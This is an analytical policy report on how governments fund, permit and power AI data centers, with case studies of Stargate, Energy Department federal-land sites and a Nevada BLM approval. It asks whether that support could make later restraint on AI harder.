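# State financing, permitting and energy support for AI data centers, and its effect on later restraint

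## How governments support AI data centers, and why that might make restraint harder

Governments help companies build very large AI data centers through grants, loans, tax relief, public land, quick permits and electricity, and sometimes by having the head of government attend the announcement. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and the Gulf states all offer some mix of these, mostly citing economic growth and national security.

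Governments may one day want to stop or limit AI development because of its risks. Some people who study those risks worry that this may be harder for governments that have helped finance and publicly backed data centers. The worry is plausible but easy to overstate, because private companies are spending enormous sums of their own and voters in many places have turned against data centers.

### What an AI data center is

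A large data center is a warehouse-like building with rows of server racks and the networking, power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. This description comes from *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of US policy for the progressive think tank Climate and Community Institute. Conventional data centers mostly use general-purpose processors, while AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.

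The industry measures the size of AI data centers in watts. The electricity a site can draw is a steadier guide to how much computing it can hold than the number of chips, because operators replace chips every few years and each generation differs from the last. Electricity is also what builders now struggle most to get. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site, run by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

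These figures cover "IT power", meaning power for the computers alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, adds 20 to 50 percent for cooling and other overhead, and finds that sites use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need a plot larger than 450 soccer fields.

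Data center chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips process huge amounts of data together and gradually adjust the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model for users. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A big campus can do both, so if a government banned the largest training runs, the campus could still earn money from inference.

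### The forms of support

| Form | What the government does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays part of the cost and asks for no repayment | Direct funding |
| Loans and equity | Lends to the builder, guarantees its debts or buys shares | Direct funding |
| Purchase commitments | Promises to buy computing time, which helps the builder borrow | Direct funding |
| Tax relief | Gives up sales, property or income tax | Tax expenditure |
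| Land | Leases or sells public sites | Enabling support |
| Permits | Shortens environmental and planning reviews | Enabling support |
| Electricity | Gives a site priority on the grid or keeps old power plants open | Enabling support |
| Endorsement | Announces the project or declares AI a national priority | Enabling support |

Direct funding is government spending on AI computing. Enabling support is help that needs little or no public spending. Tax relief falls between the two because it involves no direct spending but reduces government revenue. Economists call the lost revenue a tax expenditure.

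Governments often combine several forms of support. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes a US administration that lowers the risk of building data centers and power plants, opens new markets for American-aligned AI infrastructure, and takes shares in key suppliers. What counts as support is disputed. Yau and colleagues include $50 billion in federal taxes that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided in 2025. Much of that comes from tax rules open to companies in any industry, so counting it as aid to data centers defines the term too broadly.

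Enabling support can still be expensive for ratepayers, the customers who pay for a utility's investments through their bills. Yau and colleagues estimate that keeping every aging fossil-fuel plant open past its retirement date could cost them $3 billion. Defenders of enabling support answer that it removes obstacles only the state can remove. New kinds of power plant face uncertain technology and slow permits, and both make financing more expensive. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* argues that where federal policy calls for faster risk-taking, the government has a responsibility to help lower those costs.

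### How much private companies spend

Five American companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, for up to $88 billion. The total approaches the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense each year. Some of the planned investment has little to do with AI, since SpaceX also builds rockets and Amazon also builds warehouses.

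Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025, according to Chen's brief from Data & Society (2026). That figure would be too low as a measure of total capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent on a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

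Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that have not yet begun, some of them 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Each company reports its commitments differently, and part of the money is for things other than data centers. Adding the $3 trillion to the yearly totals would count some spending twice, because many of these orders will be recorded as capital spending when they fall due.

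At the 2026 rate, a public grant of $1 billion would pay for less than eleven hours of the five companies' investment. A grant would have to be huge to determine whether firms this rich build at all. A grid connection could matter more to them. Yau and colleagues observe that the industry finds endless ways to raise finance but has much more trouble producing energy infrastructure. The calculation is different for smaller companies and for countries where the state itself is an owner.

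### The argument in steps

Restraint, in what follows, means government action that stops or limits the building, training or release of an AI system because of its risks. The case that public support makes restraint harder runs like this:

1. A government backs a buildout.
2. Builders spend the money, the parties sign contracts, and nearby communities come to rely on the revenue and the work.
3. Evidence appears that nobody can show a frontier system, one of the most capable models of its day, to be safe.
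4. Restraint would reduce the value of what the government backed.
5. Officials therefore hesitate, and act late, weakly or not at all.

Officials could have good or bad reasons to hesitate before imposing restraint. Sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover, whatever the government decides next, so a rational official would ignore it. But people often put more into a failing course because of what they have already put in, which researchers call escalation of commitment. Exit cost is what the government would lose or have to pay if it withdrew support or imposed restraint, and officials can sensibly weigh it. Lock-in occurs when exit costs grow high enough to change a decision that officials would otherwise make on its merits.

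Restraint would not necessarily make data centers lose their value. A regime that capped training but allowed inference on existing models would leave the chips useful, and Barnett recommends such a design partly because it would be less expensive and politically easier. But Barnett also expects large investments to rest on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, and a training cap would reduce the part of a data center's value that depends on that improvement.

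### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Among writers on AI safety, Barnett comes closest to arguing that government support for data centers could make later restraint harder. Barnett argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraint will grow, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. Barnett classes this dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. However, the paper covers investment in general and does not single out public subsidy.

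The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argues in *Too Big to Fail* that public investment will lock in infrastructure whose costs the public will carry for years, and compares the approach to an industry bailout. Yau and colleagues similarly describe a sense in Washington that AI is "too strategic to fail". These critics mainly fear corporate power. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* focuses on the same concern, recalling how subsidized American railroads became private monopolies. The five-step argument combines the mechanism these critics describe with Barnett's worry about dangerous models.

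Private investment alone might make governments just as hesitant to restrain AI, which is one reason to doubt that public support is the cause. The AI Now Institute itself points out that seven technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," the economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez. A government that had spent nothing on data centers would still hesitate to adopt restrictions that could hurt its voters' pensions. It is hard to isolate how much public support adds to that hesitation.

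Economists who study foreign investment have also long described an opposite effect, the "obsolescing bargain". Before construction, a company can threaten to go elsewhere. Afterwards, it cannot easily move its investment, and the host government can raise taxes or reopen the terms for land and power. On this view, a finished data center strengthens the state's position, although a state that uses its power abruptly will scare off the next investor.

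*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes public opposition to data centers as one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 US midterm elections, and lists temporary halts to construction in places including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. According to figures from The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), local resistance ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Yau and colleagues count $156 billion for 2025 alone, but their total also includes stalled projects.

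These refusals show that officials can say no to data centers. But most involve buildings that do not exist yet, when few people depend on them and withdrawing is easy. Most are also based on electricity bills, water use and noise. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would restrict an operating campus because of the AI models being trained there.

### Four routes from support to hesitation

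Government support most obviously makes restraint harder when it puts public money at risk. If a government has lent to a data center company or owns shares in it, restraint can cause the government a financial loss. A grant already paid out creates no such loss, though it can be embarrassing.

Contracts can make restraint harder by exposing the state to legal claims. A company that holds a signed lease, power agreement or tax agreement may sue for compensation when the state changes course, and a foreign investor may be able to seek arbitration under a treaty. Even a claim that would fail can make a cautious ministry act more slowly.

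Local revenue and jobs matter most to counties, towns and the legislators who represent them. Property taxes can pay for schools, and construction employs many people for a few years, but Yau and colleagues note that the finished sites offer only a handful of permanent jobs. But a town that experiences mostly the drawbacks will welcome restraint. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observes that AI's benefits are diffuse and often speculative, while higher energy costs and health effects are tangible and local.

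Officials can stake their reputations on a data center even when the government puts no money into it. A minister who has called a campus vital to the nation's future would have to explain why it should now stop work, and opponents could quote the earlier speech. Enabling support could therefore constrain a government almost as much as a loan.

### Four kinds of restraint

The bluntest measure is a halt on construction, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed for the whole United States in a bill announced in March 2026. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object that pausing data centers means pausing AI, and that the delay would not provide extra time for work on safety. Some people who want restraint also dislike the idea. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that a temporary halt would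 probably not slow AI much and could provoke a backlash against more important rules. A halt would hurt half-built projects most, while finished ones might gain because computing would become scarcer.

A cap on training runs forbids any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Barnett's version would put all but the smallest clusters of chips in monitored data centers and let inference continue. Inspectors can find and watch very large campuses far more easily than scattered hardware, so the same state-backed site could make a cap harder to adopt politically but easier to carry out. If rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off altogether and lose the income from inference too.

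A ban on releasing a model stops its developer from selling it or publishing its weights, the numbers that training produced. The data center can still be used for other work, so the developer bears most of the direct cost. A release ban is a weaker safeguard than a training cap because the model already exists. The weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte, and Barnett points out that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

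Limits on chip supply take effect before chips reach a data center. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so new production is fairly easy to track. If a country has given land and power to a campus but imports its chips, the decision to limit supply may rest with a foreign government, and the host government could be left with an expensive, half-empty building.

A reader can therefore examine any case of state support by asking what the state gave, who now depends on it, what would be lost if the state withdrew it, and what happened when someone tried to withdraw it.

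## Stargate: a private project announced at the White House

Stargate, OpenAI's program to build AI data centers, is the American buildout most closely tied to President Donald Trump. Trump announced it on January 21, 2025, the first full day of his new term, beside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The government gave Stargate a presidential endorsement and a promise of quick approvals, but nobody at the event offered federal money.

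### What the partners and the president promised

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, were to provide the initial equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

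The $500 billion was a goal, and OpenAI was still finalizing agreements for campuses beyond the first. Trump spoke of "at least" $500 billion, while the Associated Press report in PBS's *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment* (2025) used "up to."

Trump's own promises mostly concerned electricity. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), he offered to use emergency declarations so that the companies could build power plants beside their data centers. When asked, he said he would not rescind President Biden's order opening federal land to data centers. Two days later, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he could approve such plants himself and spare builders years of waiting, Utility Dive reported.

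### What the companies had already begun

The first campus was well under way by then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing in Abilene, Texas, to May 2024, more than five months before the presidential election. Ellison told the White House audience that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction. The name also predated the announcement. In March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, costing up to $100 billion.

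The executives nevertheless thanked Trump as if the project depended on the election. Ellison said it would have been impossible without the president. Son said the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost, and the timing is consistent with that for SoftBank's share. Son had promised Trump $100 billion in December 2024, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and the partners signed their agreement the day before the announcement. But executives who need permits have good reason to flatter a president, so these statements are poor evidence of what the companies would have done if he had lost.

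OpenAI (2025) praised Trump again that September, crediting his leadership and policies with faster progress than expected, but did not say which policies had helped. The president's emergency powers also do not cover every approval a site needs. The gas plant for the second Texas campus needed a state permit, which Texas granted in November 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*).

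### From joint venture to umbrella term

Construction went ahead, but the joint venture that Trump announced had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's summary of a February 2026 report by The Information. The partners disagreed about who was responsible for what, and Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* describes a dispute over who would ultimately control the sites. OpenAI tried to build on its own but could not raise the money, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank for separate deals with each.

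OpenAI's deal with Oracle is larger than its deal with SoftBank. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a partnership that OpenAI valued at more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle sold bonds twice in the second half of 2025. OpenAI works with SoftBank mainly through SB Energy, a SoftBank company that builds data centers and power plants. SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy, according to *Top Data Center News for 5th* (Oladimeji, 2026).

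OpenAI has in practice abandoned the joint venture and now prefers to lease computing capacity over the long term, according to a Financial Times report summarized in EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI calls Stargate an "umbrella" for its computing strategy, and the label also covers a campus in the United Arab Emirates.

Epoch AI's survey *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) found active development at seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand. The capacities below are for whole facilities, including cooling.

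| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned capacity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | On site |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Grid |
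| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

OpenAI is the customer at all seven sites, but other companies own the chips and build the sites. If restraint made the sites less valuable, Oracle, SoftBank, the developers and their lenders would share the losses with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* estimates that the Milam site's capital cost is $32.5 billion, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates $53 billion for the Shackelford campus.

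Stargate has much less capacity running than it has announced. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States three years early. But "securing" capacity means arranging for it, and most of those buildings did not yet exist. Abilene had 206 megawatts of power for its computers at the end of 2025. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered 618 megawatts there, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings brought the total to 824 megawatts by November 1. That makes Abilene the third-largest AI data center Epoch AI tracks, but it is less than a tenth of the 10 gigawatts. Abilene's estimated cost is about 6 percent of the $500 billion. Money has also gone to other campuses, but Epoch AI's records still showed the five other large sites under construction when they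 were last updated, between May and September 2026.

A limit on training would still affect Abilene first. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5, its most capable model as of April 2026, there, though the campus also runs inference.

In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta considered taking the space, and by mid-April Microsoft had partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In this one small test of withdrawal, losing a tenant therefore cost the developer little, at a time when computing was scarce. A government limit on all large training runs would be a harder test, because it would also reduce demand from replacement tenants.

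### The backstop OpenAI asked for and then disowned

By late 2025 OpenAI had taken on commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, by Altman's figures, against annual revenue of roughly $20 billion, and it began asking the federal government for help with the cost. In a letter to the White House science office dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI proposed widening the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit worth 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip factory, to cover AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment such as transformers. The credit would have cost the Treasury at most $175 billion for Stargate, if all $500 billion of the project had qualified. The change could therefore have made a privately financed project one of the largest recipients of federal aid.

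On November 5, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" for its borrowing. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders only if the borrower cannot, and lenders charge less interest because of that protection. Friar's remark immediately started a dispute about bailouts. She retracted it the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

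Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said loan guarantees had been discussed for chip factories in the United States. His denial did not cover the tax credit request, because a credit is not a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major AI developers and that others would replace any that failed. He still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

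That line matters for later restraint. If the Treasury had guaranteed OpenAI's debts, and a later government limited training so much that OpenAI lost revenue and defaulted, the government would have to repay the lenders. Officials would know this before they voted for the limit, so the guarantee would be a particularly direct exit cost. Without a guarantee, the first losses fall on private investors.

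### Ohio: federal land and a private guarantor

The federal government became more directly involved in Stargate's largest site. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a 10-gigawatt data center with its own power supply at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio (CBS News, *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*). OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August. OpenAI (2026) expects to get about 8 gigawatts of computing power from the campus and says it is working with the department, among others.

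SB Energy will own and operate the campus. It also plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The money for the gas generation comes from Japan, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032. OpenAI predicts 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones, so a halt would hurt the most workers during construction.

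Nvidia has taken on a version of the risk that Sacks refused on the government's behalf. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, paying up to $105 billion of the shortfall if SB Energy has to sell the site. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia is guaranteeing the property's value, and that the guarantee takes effect only if OpenAI misses specified payments or becomes insolvent. A training cap alone would not trigger it. But if a cap ruined OpenAI, Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, would have to pay just as its own sales were falling.

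The federal government has far less cash at risk in Pike County than Nvidia does, but officials still have a reason to want the campus finished because the government has a property to redevelop and an announcement to live up to.

### Can an endorsement bind a president?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses by retreating from a public commitment. Trump presented Stargate as part of his record, calling it a declaration of confidence in the country under a new president. He counted it toward the nearly $3 trillion of new investment he said had been secured by the end of his first full business day. Son promised to reach the $500 billion "within your term", which ends in January 2029. If Trump ordered the work stopped before then, his opponents could easily contrast the order with these statements.

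The joint venture's later history suggests the opposite. The company Trump introduced never operated as described, and OpenAI pulled out of the expansion of its most famous site. Neither event did Trump any obvious political damage, because construction continued under other owners. His endorsement was loose enough to survive large changes in the project. A president could probably also describe a campus limited to inference as a success, but stopping construction altogether would be much harder to explain.

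The endorsement has also become politically harder to maintain. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The same month, Trump held a roundtable on protecting electricity customers (transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable*, 2026). Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan campus. Trump did not back away from his endorsement. He attacked opponents of data centers in posts on August 31 and September 14, 2026, and on the second date he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

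Trump's posts show a strong attachment to the buildout, but they cannot show that his endorsement caused it. He may have felt bound by his earlier boasts and taken criticism of the buildings as criticism of himself. But he would have acted the same way if he simply believed that the country needed data centers to compete with China, which was a reason he gave on the day of the launch.

In early November 2026 Trump told reporters that he did not mind "guardrails" on AI, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He had moved from "hoax" to "guardrails" in under two months while continuing to promote construction. That suggests a president can promote data centers and still accept some rules for the models inside them. But the condition about China would rule out many of the stricter rules, and a remark to reporters is a much weaker step than imposing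 a limit on training that costs Oracle or Nvidia money.

An endorsement also commits only the president who gave it. The next president could disown Stargate without contradicting anything they had said themselves, but the Ohio lease will still be in force after the next four presidential elections.

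## US federal land and faster permits for data centers

OpenAI's Ohio campus will stand on land where the federal government once enriched uranium. President Biden began opening federal land to AI companies with an order signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump said the following week that he would not rescind it, then revoked it in July. His own order kept the offer of land and quick permits but dropped Biden's conditions on developers. The Energy Department has since offered old nuclear sites, and the Interior Department has begun looking for public land in the West.

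### What the two orders offered

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them for "frontier AI data centers". A data center counted as frontier if it could develop a model roughly as good as the best of its day, or one that took as much computation. The order set no minimum size in megawatts or dollars. Companies were to compete for the sites, and the target was for the data centers to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

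Trump's order, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also helps projects on private land, and it goes by size. It defines a data center project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work, whether training or inference. To benefit, a project must meet one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
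- it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

Any data center that meets the order's definition already passes its 100-megawatt test, so the other tests matter mainly for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as power lines and chip factories.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before major actions such as leasing land or issuing a permit. Trump's order directs agencies to rely more on categorical exclusions, which are types of action that an agency has found normally do no significant environmental harm and can therefore approve without a detailed study. Biden had also asked for new exclusions, but for federal sites, and he paired them with a general review of data centers' environmental effects.

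Trump's order also tells agencies to presume that funding less than half of a project's cost gives them too little control to require an environmental review. A $100 billion campus could therefore receive almost $50 billion in federal aid without the aid alone triggering a review. The presumption does not help a company that wants to build on federal land, because granting a lease is itself a federal action.

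FAST-41 is a process for coordinating permits, named after part of a 2015 transportation law. When a project needs approval from several agencies, a federal Permitting Council helps them agree on a timetable and posts it online. Under Trump's order, the council can list a data center as a "transparency project", which only makes its schedule public. It can then quickly move the project to "covered" status, which brings full coordination. FAST-41 does not change what a developer must prove to get a permit. Biden's order offered the same process to developers on federal sites.

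The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up these projects by revising the rules on air, water and toxic substances that affect them, and by identifying polluted sites that developers could reuse. A single consultation on endangered species is to cover ten years of common construction work.

Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). OpenAI's finance chief requested loan guarantees that November, then disowned the request. Biden's order said AI companies must pay for their own infrastructure, though it asked agencies whether existing loan programs could help on federal sites.

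### The conditions Trump dropped

Biden's order required the departments to write conditions into each lease. Tenants would have to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, pay fair market rent, and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual removal of the buildings. They would also have to follow security standards that protected model weights, and plan to offer spare computing time to small firms. Officials were to consider labor standards and the effect on other customers' electricity bills when choosing among bidders.

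One condition addressed dangerous models directly by requiring data center owners and operators to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that evaluated AI models. The agreement would cover joint research and evaluations of models developed or run at the site, to assess national security "or other significant risks". It would have given officials a regular way to learn what the models could do, so the government, as the site's landlord, would have been better able to act on any risks. The agreement would not have let the government stop a training run.

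Trump's order contains none of these conditions. Agencies may still negotiate similar terms into individual leases, but the president no longer tells them to.

The order should be easy to undo. It creates no right that a company can enforce against the government, and any spending depends on money from Congress. A later president could revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's, but leases signed in the meantime would remain in force.

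### From 16 sites to a few

In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible federal sites for AI data centers and asked companies for ideas, according to Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025). The department wanted data centers running by the end of 2027, the same target Biden had set. The sites included national laboratories and the former uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, according to Energy Connects' *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers*.

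The department then picked four sites to go forward: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The Portsmouth plant in Ohio, where OpenAI is now the tenant, was not one of them, but the department announced a campus there four months before it announced the one at Paducah.

| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Progress in 2026 |
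|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | Mainly gas | OpenAI signed as tenant in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partnership announced in July |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW, gas at first and nuclear later | Developer chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | None | Department turned proposals down |

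Neither Portsmouth nor Paducah will meet the 2027 target, and the department expects construction at Paducah to finish only in 2031.

The engineering contractor Amentum is to negotiate a "phased" lease at Savannah River, a site that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. If "phased" means that the Department of Energy hands over land in stages, the department could stop between stages much more easily than after a full campus is running.

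Oak Ridge is the one site where the department has scaled back its plans. In October 2025 it promoted two parcels there, of 95 and 150 acres, to companies and requested proposals. It received some by the December deadline but is turning them down for now, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, and had not decided whether Oak Ridge would ever host large data centers.

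Two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though these do not apply inside the city. The department did not cite local opposition as a reason for its retreat. Retreating was easy because nobody had signed a lease or begun building, and the bidders lost little more than the work they had put into their proposals.

### Paducah: what the government gives and keeps

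The enrichment plant at Paducah closed in 2013. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the Energy Department's plan for the site, a privately funded campus costing more than $100 billion. Brookfield, a New York investment firm, will develop and operate the data center. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, will build and own the gas plant and the batteries.

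Tamborrino (2026) reports in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that about 1.2 of the campus's 1.8 gigawatts will go to computing and that the campus is due to be finished in 2032. The department expects 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That is more than $160 million of investment for each permanent job.

The department has announced no federal money for construction. It is providing land that already has transmission capacity, water infrastructure and fiber connections, which could save the developers years. It has also given the project strong political backing. Kentucky congressman Andy Barr thanked the energy secretary for securing "a long-term commitment from the federal government".

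The government remains the landlord at Paducah and is responsible for the cleanup, which includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. The department expects to finish this work in 2065 at a cost of about $17 billion, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The department will therefore be working at the site for more than 30 years after the data center is due to open, whatever happens to the AI industry.

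The project still needs approvals that the department cannot grant. Kentucky's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, must approve the agreement to supply the campus with electricity, so it could delay or block the project even though the site is on federal land. Pounds reported that the federal lease was also still unfinished in late August.

The department's announcement doesn't give the rent, lease length or termination terms. The cost of ending the arrangement would depend on the lease terms and when the government acts. Before anyone signs the lease, the department could probably withdraw as cheaply as it did at Oak Ridge. Canceling during construction would eliminate the most jobs, as in Ohio. Once the campus was finished, Brookfield would have a large investment in buildings on land it did not own, and it could sue for breach of contract unless the lease allowed the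 cancellation.

A general limit on AI training would differ legally from an eviction. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is usually not liable for its contractors' losses from laws that apply to everyone, though courts have made exceptions. Congress might therefore be able to cap training nationwide without compensating Brookfield.

The losses from closing the campus would also be uneven. NextEra's gas plant will connect to the regional grid and could sell power to other customers if there were enough demand, but the data center would have fewer alternative uses. Biden's order would have made the tenant pay to remove the data center. Without such a clause, the department could be left with an abandoned building on a site where it is already paying to demolish an enrichment plant.

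### The Interior Department's search

The Interior Department controls far more land. Its Bureau of Land Management oversees about 245 million acres, mostly in 12 western states. The bureau has asked its state directors to find land suitable for data centers, and they have sent lists to the department's leaders, according to two people cited in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has also met quietly with the largest cloud companies.

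According to the Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*, the bureau approved a data center on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, in June 2026, citing Trump's order. It was the first data center the bureau had approved on land it manages.

The developer, Townsite Solar 2, had first wanted to build on city-owned land. On May 20 the city's planning commission voted 6-1 against advancing the project, according to Nevada congresswoman Dina Titus's letter to the bureau (2026). The bureau approved the federal site on June 26. By July 7 the developer had withdrawn its city application, before the city council could take the final vote. The federal site was less than half a mile away, according to E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*.

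The bureau moved fast because it reused an earlier review. In 2023 it had approved a 19-megawatt solar farm on the same land. It later found that a 167-megawatt data center was "essentially like" the solar farm, so the earlier study was enough and no further public comment was needed. One of its reasons was that both projects would look geometric and stand less than 30 feet high, according to Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center*.

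The data center differs from a solar farm in its use of electricity and water. A solar farm supplies power, while the data center would draw three times as much power as Boulder City does from the substation that serves the city, according to the city's appeal, quoted in Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing a federally-approved data center* (2026). Construction would take more than 560 acre-feet of water, compared with 25 for the solar farm, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026), which the environmental group filed jointly with the Sierra Club. According to the same notice, the right to use the land lasts 27.5 years, although the developer plans to operate for at least 50. A future government could therefore refuse to renew the grant about halfway through the data center's planned life.

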